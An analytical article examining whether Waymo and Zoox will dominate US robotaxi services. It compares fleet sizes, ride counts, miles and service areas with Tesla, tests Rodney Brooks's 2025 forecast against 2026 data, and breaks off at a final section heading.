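# Will Waymo and Zoox Dominate US Driverless Ride Services?

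## What a driverless ride service is and how the US market formed

A driverless ride service is a taxi service in which the car drives itself. A passenger requests a ride on a phone, and a car arrives with no company employee on board, drives to the destination and moves on to the next passenger. People call these cars robotaxis. The operator is the company that runs the cars and is responsible for them on the road, whichever app sells the ride. Three companies dominate the American discussion: Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet; Zoox, which belongs to Amazon; and the electric-car maker Tesla. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the older phrase "self-driving car" first meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere, and only later came to mean taxi fleets that feel like Uber or Lyft with nobody at the wheel.

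### The levels of automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving systems using a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an engineering body for the transport industries. Its six levels depend on who controls steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who handles the fallback, which means taking over when something breaks or when the car is about to leave the conditions its system can handle. Engineers call those conditions (which streets, what weather, what hours) the operational design domain.

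| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and system share | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Set conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere a human could drive |

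For ride services, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4 automation. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but it recognises only some of the events on a road, so a human has to watch constantly. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch. If a computer fails or the weather turns bad, the system itself must bring the car to a safe state, for instance by parking at the roadside. Level 4 systems drive only in limited places and conditions, which is why every robotaxi company has a service area, a mapped zone in which it accepts rides. Level 3, where the person may look away but must take over on request, is a poor fit for taxis because passengers can't be expected to drive.

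An automation level describes what the maker designed the system to do, not how well it performs on the road. A Level 2 car that goes a thousand miles without a correction remains Level 2 because its maker still expects somebody to supervise. SAE International states that observation alone cannot establish a system's level. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, puts Waymo's cars at Level 4 and the "Full Self-Driving" feature in privately owned Teslas at Level 2, despite its name. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the country needs its driver's full attention, so people who want to travel at Level 4 have to use a ride service.

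### Safety drivers, safety monitors and remote assistance

All of these companies back up their software with people. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and can take over at once. A safety monitor sits elsewhere in the car, usually in the front passenger seat, and can stop it but has no steering wheel or pedals within reach. A ride with either aboard is not driverless.

These terms describe individual rides, and one company can offer several kinds. Brooks reports that Tesla's monitors in Austin sometimes had to move to the driver's seat, and the passenger was then in an ordinary Tesla with a human driver and driver-assistance software. At the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody in front, but its trips to the city's airport still had a person in the front seat.

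Remote assistance comes from staff outside the car, and SAE International distinguishes it from remote driving. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time and can overrule the system. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets something it cannot manage, while the system continues to do all of the driving. In one example from the SAE standard, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and clears the car to proceed.

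Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) is the company's own account of how this works. When the software cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to an agent, such as which lane a strange arrangement of cones is meant to close. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a certain lane or sketch a path for it, though the software may reject that advice. If the car stays stuck, a roadside crew retrieves it by hand. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is too few to watch each car continuously, let alone steer it.

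Not everyone accepts the label. The vehicle-safety specialist Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, concedes that the agents are not full remote operators but argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", which would raise questions about their qualifications, especially as some work abroad. Brooks holds that a car that depends on remote helpers falls somewhat short of Level 4. He is probably wrong under the text of the standard, because both of its examples of remote assistance involve Level 4 vehicles, and in one of them the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. His complaint is stronger as a point about cost, because somebody has to pay the helpers.

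### How a robotaxi works

A driverless car first uses sensors to detect what is around it. Cameras pick up the colour and lettering the system needs to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, day or night. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and copes better with rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation system, with a range of up to 500 metres.

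The car also carries a map far more detailed than the one on a phone. Waymo makes this map by driving sensor-equipped vehicles down each street of a city. During a trip, the system locates the car by comparing what the sensors detect with the map, according to Automotive Dive. Contrary Research reports that this works even when the satellite signal drops out. As of June 2025, Waymo tested in unmapped places but did not sell rides there.

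The driving software then turns all this into movement. The Robot Report divides Zoox's software into perception, which identifies the things around the car and how each is moving; prediction, which estimates what they will do next; and planning, which chooses the car's path. Other companies divide the steps differently or merge them.

Much of the rest is ordinary fleet work. Cars return to a depot, where workers clean them and plug them in. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a car, and Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 to go and shut it. Riders book through Waymo's own app in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In Austin and Atlanta they book through Uber's app, where they can state a preference for a Waymo but may still get a human driver.

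The companies disagree most about sensors. Waymo and Zoox combine lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo (2026) argues for the combination because sensors fail in different ways, so lidar and radar still return measurements when rain or grime limits a camera's view. Tesla is betting that cameras with enough artificial intelligence will suffice. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* calls the Austin service the first significant test of that approach, which uses "end-to-end" AI. This roughly means that one trained network goes from camera images to driving decisions without hand-offs in between.

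The bet is largely about cost, because a carmaker that needs only cameras can turn the cars it already mass-produces into robotaxis without adding hardware. The cost gap may be narrowing, since Waymo reports that lidar and radar have become much cheaper and that its newest system has less than half as many cameras as the one before. The two camps are also closer on software than on sensors. Waymo's researchers have built an experimental end-to-end model of their own, called EMMA, which uses camera images but no lidar, though by June 2025 the company had not said whether it would ever use EMMA on the road.

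Waymo fits its equipment to other manufacturers' cars, and Tesla began with its standard Model Y, but Zoox designed a vehicle specifically for its ride service. It is about 3.6 metres long, has no steering wheel and no front or back, and seats up to four passengers on two benches facing each other. Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) emphasizes the design's comfort and tight turning. The design also changes how Zoox can test the vehicle, because it has no controls for a safety driver to use. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it removed the driver, whereas Zoox relied on simulation and analysis of the whole system. Zoox does run conventional cars with drivers to collect data, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

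### From a desert race to three rivals

Many of the people behind this industry met at races that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 2004 and 2005. The best vehicle in the first race covered 7.4 miles of a 150-mile desert course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google hired from the university teams and in 2009 began a self-driving project, whose history Contrary Research traces. In 2015, the project gave a legally blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride on public roads without a safety driver or escort. Alphabet made the project a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In 2020, Waymo opened the first driverless service for the general public in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler.

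Wide suburban roads are an easy place to start, and the next goal was a dense city centre. Brooks credits Cruise, which General Motors had invested in since 2016 and mostly owned, with the first regular service in the downtown of a major American city, San Francisco.

Cruise's lead ended on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that its system had classed the collision as a side impact, not a frontal one.

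The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because the department judged the cars unsafe for the public and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A human driver had started the accident. At a meeting the next day, officials saw video that ended when the Cruise car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise then paused driverless rides in every market, and its chief executive resigned, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

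General Motors funded Cruise's robotaxi work for another fourteen months, then announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to grow and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. It had by then invested more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM's statement does not mention the crash, though a year off the road probably hurt the business.

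Zoox moved more slowly. It started in 2014, and Amazon bought it in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. At the end of 2025, it was offering free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

Tesla came last, on 22 June 2025, when it began carrying passengers in part of Austin, Texas, with about ten Model Y cars and a flat fare of $4.20. It invited the riders, most of whom were investors and online personalities friendly to the company. Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* described a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of every car, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear how much those employees could do from there. Because each car had a safety monitor, the service was not driverless, at least at the start, although headlines called it that.

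Brooks had published his forecast three months earlier, in March 2025, after Cruise had left the market and before Tesla had carried a passenger. He named Waymo first and Zoox second as the companies that would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and added, "No one else matters." Others expect Waymo to lead alone, Tesla to overtake both, or many operators to share the market through Uber and Lyft. Any test of these forecasts has to start with which companies are carrying passengers and how many.

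## Who carries how many riders: rides, vehicles, cities and miles

Waymo gives far more driverless rides than any other company in the United States. It gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, and 1,528,823 rides in California alone that September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). On 19 October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's September breakdown of cars and square miles by city, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) updates the service area to late October.

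Tesla's numbers have changed fastest. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives a fleet of more than 1,300 vehicles, based on Robotaxi Tracker, a website that collects sightings from the public. On 17 November, the official Texas list of driverless vehicles had 1,507 Tesla cars and 1,321 from Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half of the Tesla cars were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals that joined the service in September. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written brief on Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, says the service operates in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California.

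Zoox is much smaller than Waymo. It had 105 robotaxis in July 2026, when it recalled all of them (Popa, 2026, *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*). It started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy (2026, *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*), while its San Francisco rides stayed free. Figures circulating in November put Zoox's totals at nearly one million passengers and three million miles, but no public filing confirms them.

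The table leaves out Avride and May Mobility because neither a listing nor a launch establishes that the public rides without staff on board. Avride had 317 vehicles on the Texas list at the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). May Mobility has launched commercial services in Atlanta and in Arlington, Texas.

| Measure | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
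|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | Over 500,000 paid a week; Axios, June 2026 | No comparable count | Nearly 1 million passengers in all, unconfirmed; November 2026 |
| Vehicles, nationwide | About 4,000; DiMauro, 19 October 2026 | Over 1,300 spotted by the public; Kothari, 2 December 2026 | 105; Popa, July 2026 |
| Vehicles on the Texas list | 1,321; IT之家, 17 November 2026 | 1,507; IT之家, 17 November 2026 | 35; The Next Web, 28 May 2026 |
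| Places | 14 metropolitan areas; Herger, 1 September 2026 | Seven cities, some with an employee at the wheel; DoNews, 18 October 2026 | Las Vegas and San Francisco; Road to Autonomy, August 2026 |
| Service area | At least 1,800 square miles; sum from Herger and Lambert, September and October 2026 | About 250 square miles in Houston alone; Lambert, 27 October 2026 | No figure |
| Miles to date | Over 200 million; Kothari, as of August 2026 | 10 million, some perhaps supervised; Kothari, 2 December 2026 | About 3 million, unconfirmed; November 2026 |

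### Rides

Ride counts come closest to measuring what a taxi company does, and California has the best ones. Companies that carry passengers there in automated cars report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets the deadline a month after the quarter ends, so in early December the newest numbers ran to 30 September. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo was the only company filing under the "deployment" programme, which allows fares. Zoox, Nuro, Tensor and WeRide filed under pilot programmes, which do not. Tesla was not among the filers.

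September's total averages about 51,000 rides a day, or 357,000 a week, 50% more than in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the filings, has monthly figures back to December 2023, when the total was 72,595 rides. September's total was about 21 times that.

A single month's total can overstate growth, though. Hubbard notes that rides over the whole July-to-September quarter fell 3% from the quarter before, a drop that coincided with Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways until the end of July. May 2026 had more rides than April, but it was a day longer, and April's weekly rate was slightly higher.

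Waymo publishes a national ride count only occasionally, but California's share of rides can be used to estimate one. In June, Waymo gave about 315,000 rides a week in California and more than 500,000 nationwide, so California had at most 63% of the total. If that share held, September's California count implies about 570,000 rides a week nationwide. Herger's estimate is much higher, around four million a month, because he treats 1.4 million monthly rides as the San Francisco Bay Area's when they are the whole state's. With that corrected, his method gives about 2.5 million a month, or some 585,000 a week. The two estimates agree partly because both use the California count, but 550,000 to 600,000 rides a week for September seems reasonable.

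Most headlines refer to paid rides, but some rides are free. In the last quarter of 2025, 95.5% of Waymo's completed California trips carried a fare, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, so the distinction matters little for Waymo. It matters much more for Zoox, whose pilot permit in California forbids fares. Zoox was still charging nothing there in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). Free rides show that people will try the car, but they give little indication of how many would pay.

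Press coverage often blurs the line between paid driverless rides and other rides. The newsletter Road to Autonomy points to a Los Angeles Times headline about Zoox's first paid rides that ran above a photograph of a Zoox in San Francisco, where the rides were free. A local television station reported that Tesla's "Robotaxi service" now went to San Francisco's airport. Tesla's cars there have an employee in the driver's seat and operate on the kind of permit a limousine company holds, which is also why Tesla files no ride reports. The newsletter concludes that Waymo has 100% of California's paid robotaxi rides, which follows from the permits.

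Passenger counts are higher than trip counts because some trips carry more than one person. Waymo's June 2026 filing lists 1,348,926 trips and 2,144,678 passengers, or 1.6 passengers a trip. If Zoox has carried a million passengers, that would be about 630,000 trips at Waymo's ratio, less than two weeks of Waymo's business in California. Passenger counts are also less reliable than trip counts. Waymo's ratio jumped from 1.26 in March to 1.56 in April, which looks more like a change in counting than a real increase in shared trips, and Zoox had to correct its 2025 passenger counts in February 2026.

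### Vehicles: registered, spotted and working

Since 28 May 2026, companies that carry passengers or goods in Texas without a human driver have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The public can look up how many vehicles each company has listed, but not how many rides it provides. California publishes ride counts but, according to Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting*, no current roster of active cars.

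In the first Texas count, Waymo had 577 vehicles and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026), which took the figures from the new database. Two weeks later Tesla had 69. It passed Waymo for the first time on 10 November, lost the lead briefly, and regained it on 17 November by adding 200 Cybercabs in one batch. On 26 November it added another 285 vehicles, which brought its Cybercabs alone to 1,107, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). If the number of Model Ys on the list stayed at 734, Tesla had about 1,840 cars registered in Texas by the end of the month.

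Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list. Each company adds and deletes its own vehicles, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, so the state's list contains whatever the companies enter. It does not record where a car operates or whether it has carried anyone. IT之家 mentions a video of more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a Dallas lot when only Austin riders could hail one.

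Waymo probably lists cars early as well. The September breakdown has more than 300 Waymo vehicles in Austin, 100 in Dallas, over 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio, so perhaps 500 in Texas. Eleven weeks later the Texas list had 1,321. Some of the increase must be real expansion, but 1,321 cars would be a third of Waymo's national fleet, and Texas had about an eighth of the fleet in September.

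The list also does not settle what counts as driverless. The state's definition of commercial activity excludes cars with a human driver but does not mention safety monitors in the passenger seat, so cars with a monitor may qualify too. Companies themselves declare that their vehicles qualify, and Tesla certified its cars as Level 4 after previously classifying them as Level 2.

The crowd-sourced tracker has the opposite bias, because it counts only cars that somebody has noticed. People send in licence plates and photographs, and administrators check them. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* says its totals may fall well short of real fleets. The site counts Tesla's cars by sightings but uses published company totals for Waymo's growth chart, so its figures for the two companies are not directly comparable. The database can also include cars that have stopped working.

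The counts of Tesla's fleet in May 2026 show how much the definition matters:

- 20 unsupervised cars nationwide, in Carscoops' count late in the month.
- 39 unsupervised cars nationwide, in the tracker data that CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) cited on 13 May.
- 42 cars on the Texas list on 28 May.
- 92 cars that had been in use over the previous 30 days, with or without staff aboard, also from Carscoops.

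In Austin alone, the tracker listed 48 cars serving riders, 56 inactive ones and 38 Cybercabs in a test fleet, so the size of Tesla's fleet that month depends on which cars are counted.

Company totals also go out of date quickly. Axios first reported 250,000 weekly rides and 1,500 vehicles for Waymo in its June article, then corrected the figures to 500,000 and 3,500. Even an accurate vehicle count doesn't reflect vehicle size, and a Cybercab has two seats while a Zoox has four.

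### Cities and service areas

City counts are the least precise of the common measures. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Herger's article gave 13 metropolitan areas in its opening line, 14 in its table, and 15 when counting San José separately from San Francisco. In October, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave 15. Axios had counted 11 cities in June, yet in August Road to Autonomy called Houston Waymo's tenth public market. These sources differ on where a city ends and when a service counts as open.

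City counts also combine services that differ in who can ride and whether a human is driving. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) describes a November launch for employees only. Tesla's seven cities include at least one in California, where a human sits at the wheel. In Dallas, its Model Ys did not begin running around the clock with no one in the driver's seat until 11 November.

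Service area is more informative. Waymo's September figures add up to nearly 1,600 square miles, and its October expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area brings the total to at least 1,800. Tesla's Houston zone covers about 250 square miles, compared with about 50 for Waymo there in September.

A company can easily draw a large zone and put few cars in it. Waymo's density varies widely by city. San Francisco had over 1,200 cars in 330 square miles, or nearly four per square mile. Phoenix had over 500 in 350 square miles, or about one and a half per square mile, and Houston had about one. A rider's wait depends on that density and on how many other people want a car.

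The area where a company has permission to operate can be much larger than the area it serves. In August, CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's plan to extend driverless service into more of Northern and Southern California. The approved territory covers 18 counties, about 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents. Waymo's San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego zones came to about 500 square miles in September, a little over 1% of that territory. The approval raised the number of census tracts listed in Waymo's next filing from 1,796 to 6,298, but Hubbard cautions that the trips in each tract are redacted and that the list shows which tracts Waymo reports on, not where people rode.

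Zoox's service areas are small but growing. In September it began its first airport rides, in Las Vegas (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). On 7 December it extended its San Francisco service, which had been concentrated downtown, to eight more neighbourhoods (Maxwell, 2026, *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*).

### Miles, supervised and unsupervised

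Cumulative miles measure experience, so they favour whoever started first, and they never go down. Waymo took ten years to reach its first ten million autonomous miles, which it announced in 2020, the year it opened driverless rides to the public. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million. Most of the first ten million must have been driven with a safety driver aboard, but they make up only a twentieth of the total, if they are included at all.

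The same question matters much more for Tesla, whose milestones have used several definitions. Robotaxi Tracker records 650,000 cumulative paid miles by 28 January 2026, nearly all with an employee in the car, since Tesla's unsupervised count starts only on 22 January. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that Tesla's AI chief gave that figure in July. Six weeks later, Dow (2026) covered the next milestone in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Tesla's safety report then covered 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. That total includes California as well as Texas and Florida, so it may include miles with a driver. For Dallas alone, the report gave 608,130 miles with no safety monitor.

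The December announcement switched to "autonomous" miles, and Kothari could not establish whether the ten million included supervised driving or testing. Going from 3.1 million to ten million between 18 October and 2 December takes about 150,000 miles a day, or nearly 120 a day for each of 1,300 cars. Waymo's California fleet averaged about 170 over the summer. Tesla could have driven that far without supervision, but only if nearly every car the public had spotted was out every day. It seems more likely that the ten million includes many supervised miles.

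Recent miles are a fairer measure of size than cumulative totals. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, more than three times Tesla's total to date, though 47.9% of those Waymo miles had no passenger aboard.

### Ranking the operators

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000. Nationally, Waymo's 4,000 vehicles and Tesla's 1,300 give fleet shares of 75.5% and 24.5%, and an index of about 6,300. Cumulative miles of 200 million and ten million give shares of 95.2% and 4.8%, and an index of about 9,100.

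| Measure | First | Second | Third | Index for Waymo and Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National fleet, late 2026 | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | 6,300 |
| Texas list, 28 May 2026 | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | 8,700 |
| Texas list, 17 November 2026 | Tesla | Waymo | No count | 5,000 |
| Miles to date | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | 9,100 |
| Miles a day, autumn 2026 (estimate) | Waymo | Tesla | No count | 6,900 |
| Paid driverless rides in California | Waymo | None | None | 10,000 |

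Scaling Waymo's California mileage up to its national fleet gives about 650,000 miles a day, compared with a generous estimate of 150,000 for Tesla. If Tesla's cars drive as many miles per ride as Waymo's, they would provide around 130,000 rides a week, less than a quarter of Waymo's total.

The answers differ because fleet size measures what a company could carry today, while cumulative miles measure what it has done since it began. Tesla added most of its cars within a few months, so its share of vehicles ran far ahead of its share of miles. Even if Tesla matched Waymo's daily driving tomorrow, the index for cumulative miles would still indicate a near-monopoly for a long time. Fleet size can overstate Tesla's share because it counts cars that may be parked. Daily miles are probably the best measure of the current balance, and Waymo drives about four-fifths of the two companies' total.

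Which companies are included matters as much. Adding Zoox's 105 cars lowers the fleet index only from 6,300 to 6,100, because the index squares each company's share and a small share squared adds little. But including Avride's 317 cars and Zoox's 35 in Texas lowers the state's May index from 8,700 to 4,600, with Avride in second place. A national index also averages over cities where riders may have one choice or several. In San Francisco, someone willing to pay for a driverless ride could buy one only from Waymo.

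Tesla is now second, ahead of Zoox, but the order was less clear in the summer. Zoox had 105 robotaxis in July, while Tesla's last published count before that was 69 in Texas, then the only state where it ran a fully driverless service. Zoox had probably also driven more driverless miles until some time in the autumn, if its figure of three million is right. The index that Axios reported in June already ranked Tesla ahead of Zoox, in fifth place worldwide behind Waymo and three Chinese companies. It gives 70% of its weight to autonomous operations, scale and revenue, and Zoox had not yet charged fares. By the end of November, Tesla's lead no longer depended on the weighting. Riders had logged 518 Cybercabs in Texas, nearly five times Zoox's entire July fleet, and that count excludes Tesla's Model Ys.

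## The forecast that only Waymo and Zoox matter

Tesla's rise to second place counts against Brooks's forecast, which put Zoox second and gave Tesla no place. How much it weakens the forecast depends on his exact claim, which is narrower than it looks, and on which of his reasons still hold.

### The wording and its four claims

Brooks predicted that two companies "will determine whether self driving cars are successful or abandoned" in the United States, with Waymo first and Zoox second. He dismissed all the others and added that the key measure will be the human intervention rate, because it will determine profitability. He posted the forecast on Bluesky on 26 March 2025, alongside four others on quantum computers, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models. Three weeks later he copied all five to his blog, and on 1 January 2026 he repeated them in the scorecard where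 he grades his own predictions every year. They cover 2026 through 2035 and give no dates within that span.

That makes four claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

| Claim | What would show by the end of 2035 that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Waymo is first | Another operator carries more driverless riders |
| Zoox is second | A company other than Waymo passes Zoox and stays ahead |
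| Nobody else affects the outcome | Waymo and Zoox both fail, and driverless rides carry on without them |
| The intervention rate matters most because it sets profit | An operator makes money although its cars often need help, or loses money although they rarely do |

A company can decide whether an industry survives without dominating it. Brooks could be right even if Waymo's share shrank to a quarter of the market by 2035, as long as its success in the late 2020s kept other companies spending. If Tesla would have carried on without Waymo and Zoox, he could be wrong even if the two held most of the market. Only the failure of both companies would test the forecast cleanly, because much of it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

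The claim that the rate of human interventions governs profit rests on the wages a driverless taxi saves, since every helper the company employs in place of a driver reduces that saving. Brooks's example of what can go wrong is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company paused its service. Whether the intervention rate governs profit depends on how much the helpers cost compared with cars, charging and empty miles.

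### Who counts, and who keeps promises

Brooks counts a service only when no employee is on board. He explained this rule in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, while settling an older forecast. He would accept cars that call on remote helpers, but not a service with a safety driver in either front seat. The rule is a good one because a taxi with an employee in it saves no wages and can't show that the software can drive on its own.

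He then applied the rule to Tesla, writing that its gold-painted taxis all had a human driver in them or following in a chase car. That was at best half right, because Tesla had been counting unsupervised miles since January. Miles driven with a chase car are less impressive, but nobody is driving from inside the taxi. By 3 December, TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) listed driverless Tesla rides in five Texas cities and three in Florida, so Tesla now qualifies under the rule that excluded it in 2025.

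In the same mid-2026 post, Brooks repeated that there were "only two players in the US at the moment". This was defensible as a judgement about size, since Zoox still had more robotaxis than Tesla had listed in Texas, but it was wrong under his own rule because Tesla was already carrying some riders with nobody else aboard. He was also stricter with Tesla than with Zoox, which he counted while conceding that its San Francisco service was "still not really available to the public".

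His premise about Waymo has held up much better. Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which would have doubled its cities to ten, and Brooks thought its record made that likely. In December, TechSpot counted 15 cities. They included Denver, although Brooks had pointed out in January that Waymo had promised nothing for cities with heavy snow. Waymo still warns that severe weather could force it to suspend service. Brooks has also recorded setbacks, including the retreat from freeways in May and an hours-long traffic jam across the north of San Francisco on 4 July, but no rival gained enough from them to threaten Waymo's lead. The best reason for caution comes from his own history of the industry, in which Cruise was also first and lost that position within a month.

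Brooks is least reliable on Tesla, whose service he called a "facade" in January 2026. That was a fair description of 2025. Tesla had about 30 cars in Austin, each with a safety monitor, and had reported at least seven accidents by October. That month its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling the fleet, to about 60. He had also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, and Brooks found it operating in none of them.

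But Brooks also wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. He said its car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and that he would not be surprised if it never came. Tesla began building that car, the Cybercab, in July 2026, and it was carrying riders by the autumn. Driverless Teslas now operate in Miami and Dallas, where they arrived roughly a year late, and Las Vegas and Phoenix are still on the company's list of next destinations. Brooks was right that Tesla misses its dates, but he wrongly concluded that it would not arrive. This is his most damaging error, because "no one else matters" was mainly a claim about Tesla. Cruise had gone, and no other company was making comparable promises.

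### Money, and what Cruise's closure shows

Brooks also observes that every company that had run a driverless taxi service in the United States by the end of 2025 had a giant corporation behind it: General Motors behind Cruise, Alphabet behind Waymo and Amazon behind Zoox. He infers that anyone who wants to compete will need a great deal of money.

Events since then fit the observation. On 2 December 2026, Uber and Motional began offering rides in Las Vegas with nobody behind the wheel. Motional, which develops self-driving software, had been carrying Uber passengers there with a human on board. Its announcement, Motional (2026), describes the company as majority-owned by Hyundai Motor Group, so the newcomer has a large corporation's money.

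That isn't enough to support Brooks's conclusion, though, because there are many large corporations, including Hyundai and Tesla. A newcomer can also leave more of the expense to partners than he assumes. Motional has no app for riders and finds all its customers through Uber. Even Waymo buys its cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai and has other firms run its depots, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). The capital requirement limits the number of possible competitors, but not to two.

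His last premise is that investors would not fund a third company if the leaders failed. In Brooks's milder version, driverless taxis come to a halt in the United States if Waymo and Zoox both fail. In his stronger version, other companies find it "near to impossible" to raise money if even one of the two fails or stops growing fast.

Cruise's closure is the only real test so far of the forecast's stronger version, in which the whole field depends on its leaders, and it counts against that version. Investment continued after General Motors shut down Cruise, the former leader. Waymo had $5.6 billion to expand with in 2025, Amazon kept funding Zoox, Tesla launched six months after the closure, and Hyundai stayed with Motional until its cars could drive without staff. A leader can fail without bringing down the others, particularly when, as with Cruise, much of the trouble lies in how it dealt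 with its regulators.

Cruise's failure is little evidence either way on the milder version, because a healthy Waymo was still there to reassure everyone. If Waymo and Zoox both failed, the effect on other companies would probably depend on the cause. One or more terrible crashes could turn regulators and the public against every operator, and then Brooks would be right. If the two failed because their vehicles and human helpers cost too much, a carmaker with a cheaper vehicle might see an opportunity. Tesla would have the least reason to stop, because it is betting on a cheaper vehicle.

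Brooks imagines one company's collapse frightening the backers of the next. General Motors blamed competition as well as cost when it left, so it gave up on a subsidiary that had fallen behind partly because other companies were doing well. Zoox is the company most exposed to this second danger.

Brooks's own view of how technology spreads weakens the idea that the contest is already down to two. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, argues that software typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware needs longer. He first sat through a talk on a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987. He wrote that Waymo is the clear leader in the American market, but at a scale that is tiny next to the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the country. If he is right, most of the market of 2035 doesn't exist yet, and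 latecomers have a good deal of time. He could answer that latecomers need money to last that long, but he would then be relying on the capital premise alone.

### Zoox's vehicle and its late arrivals

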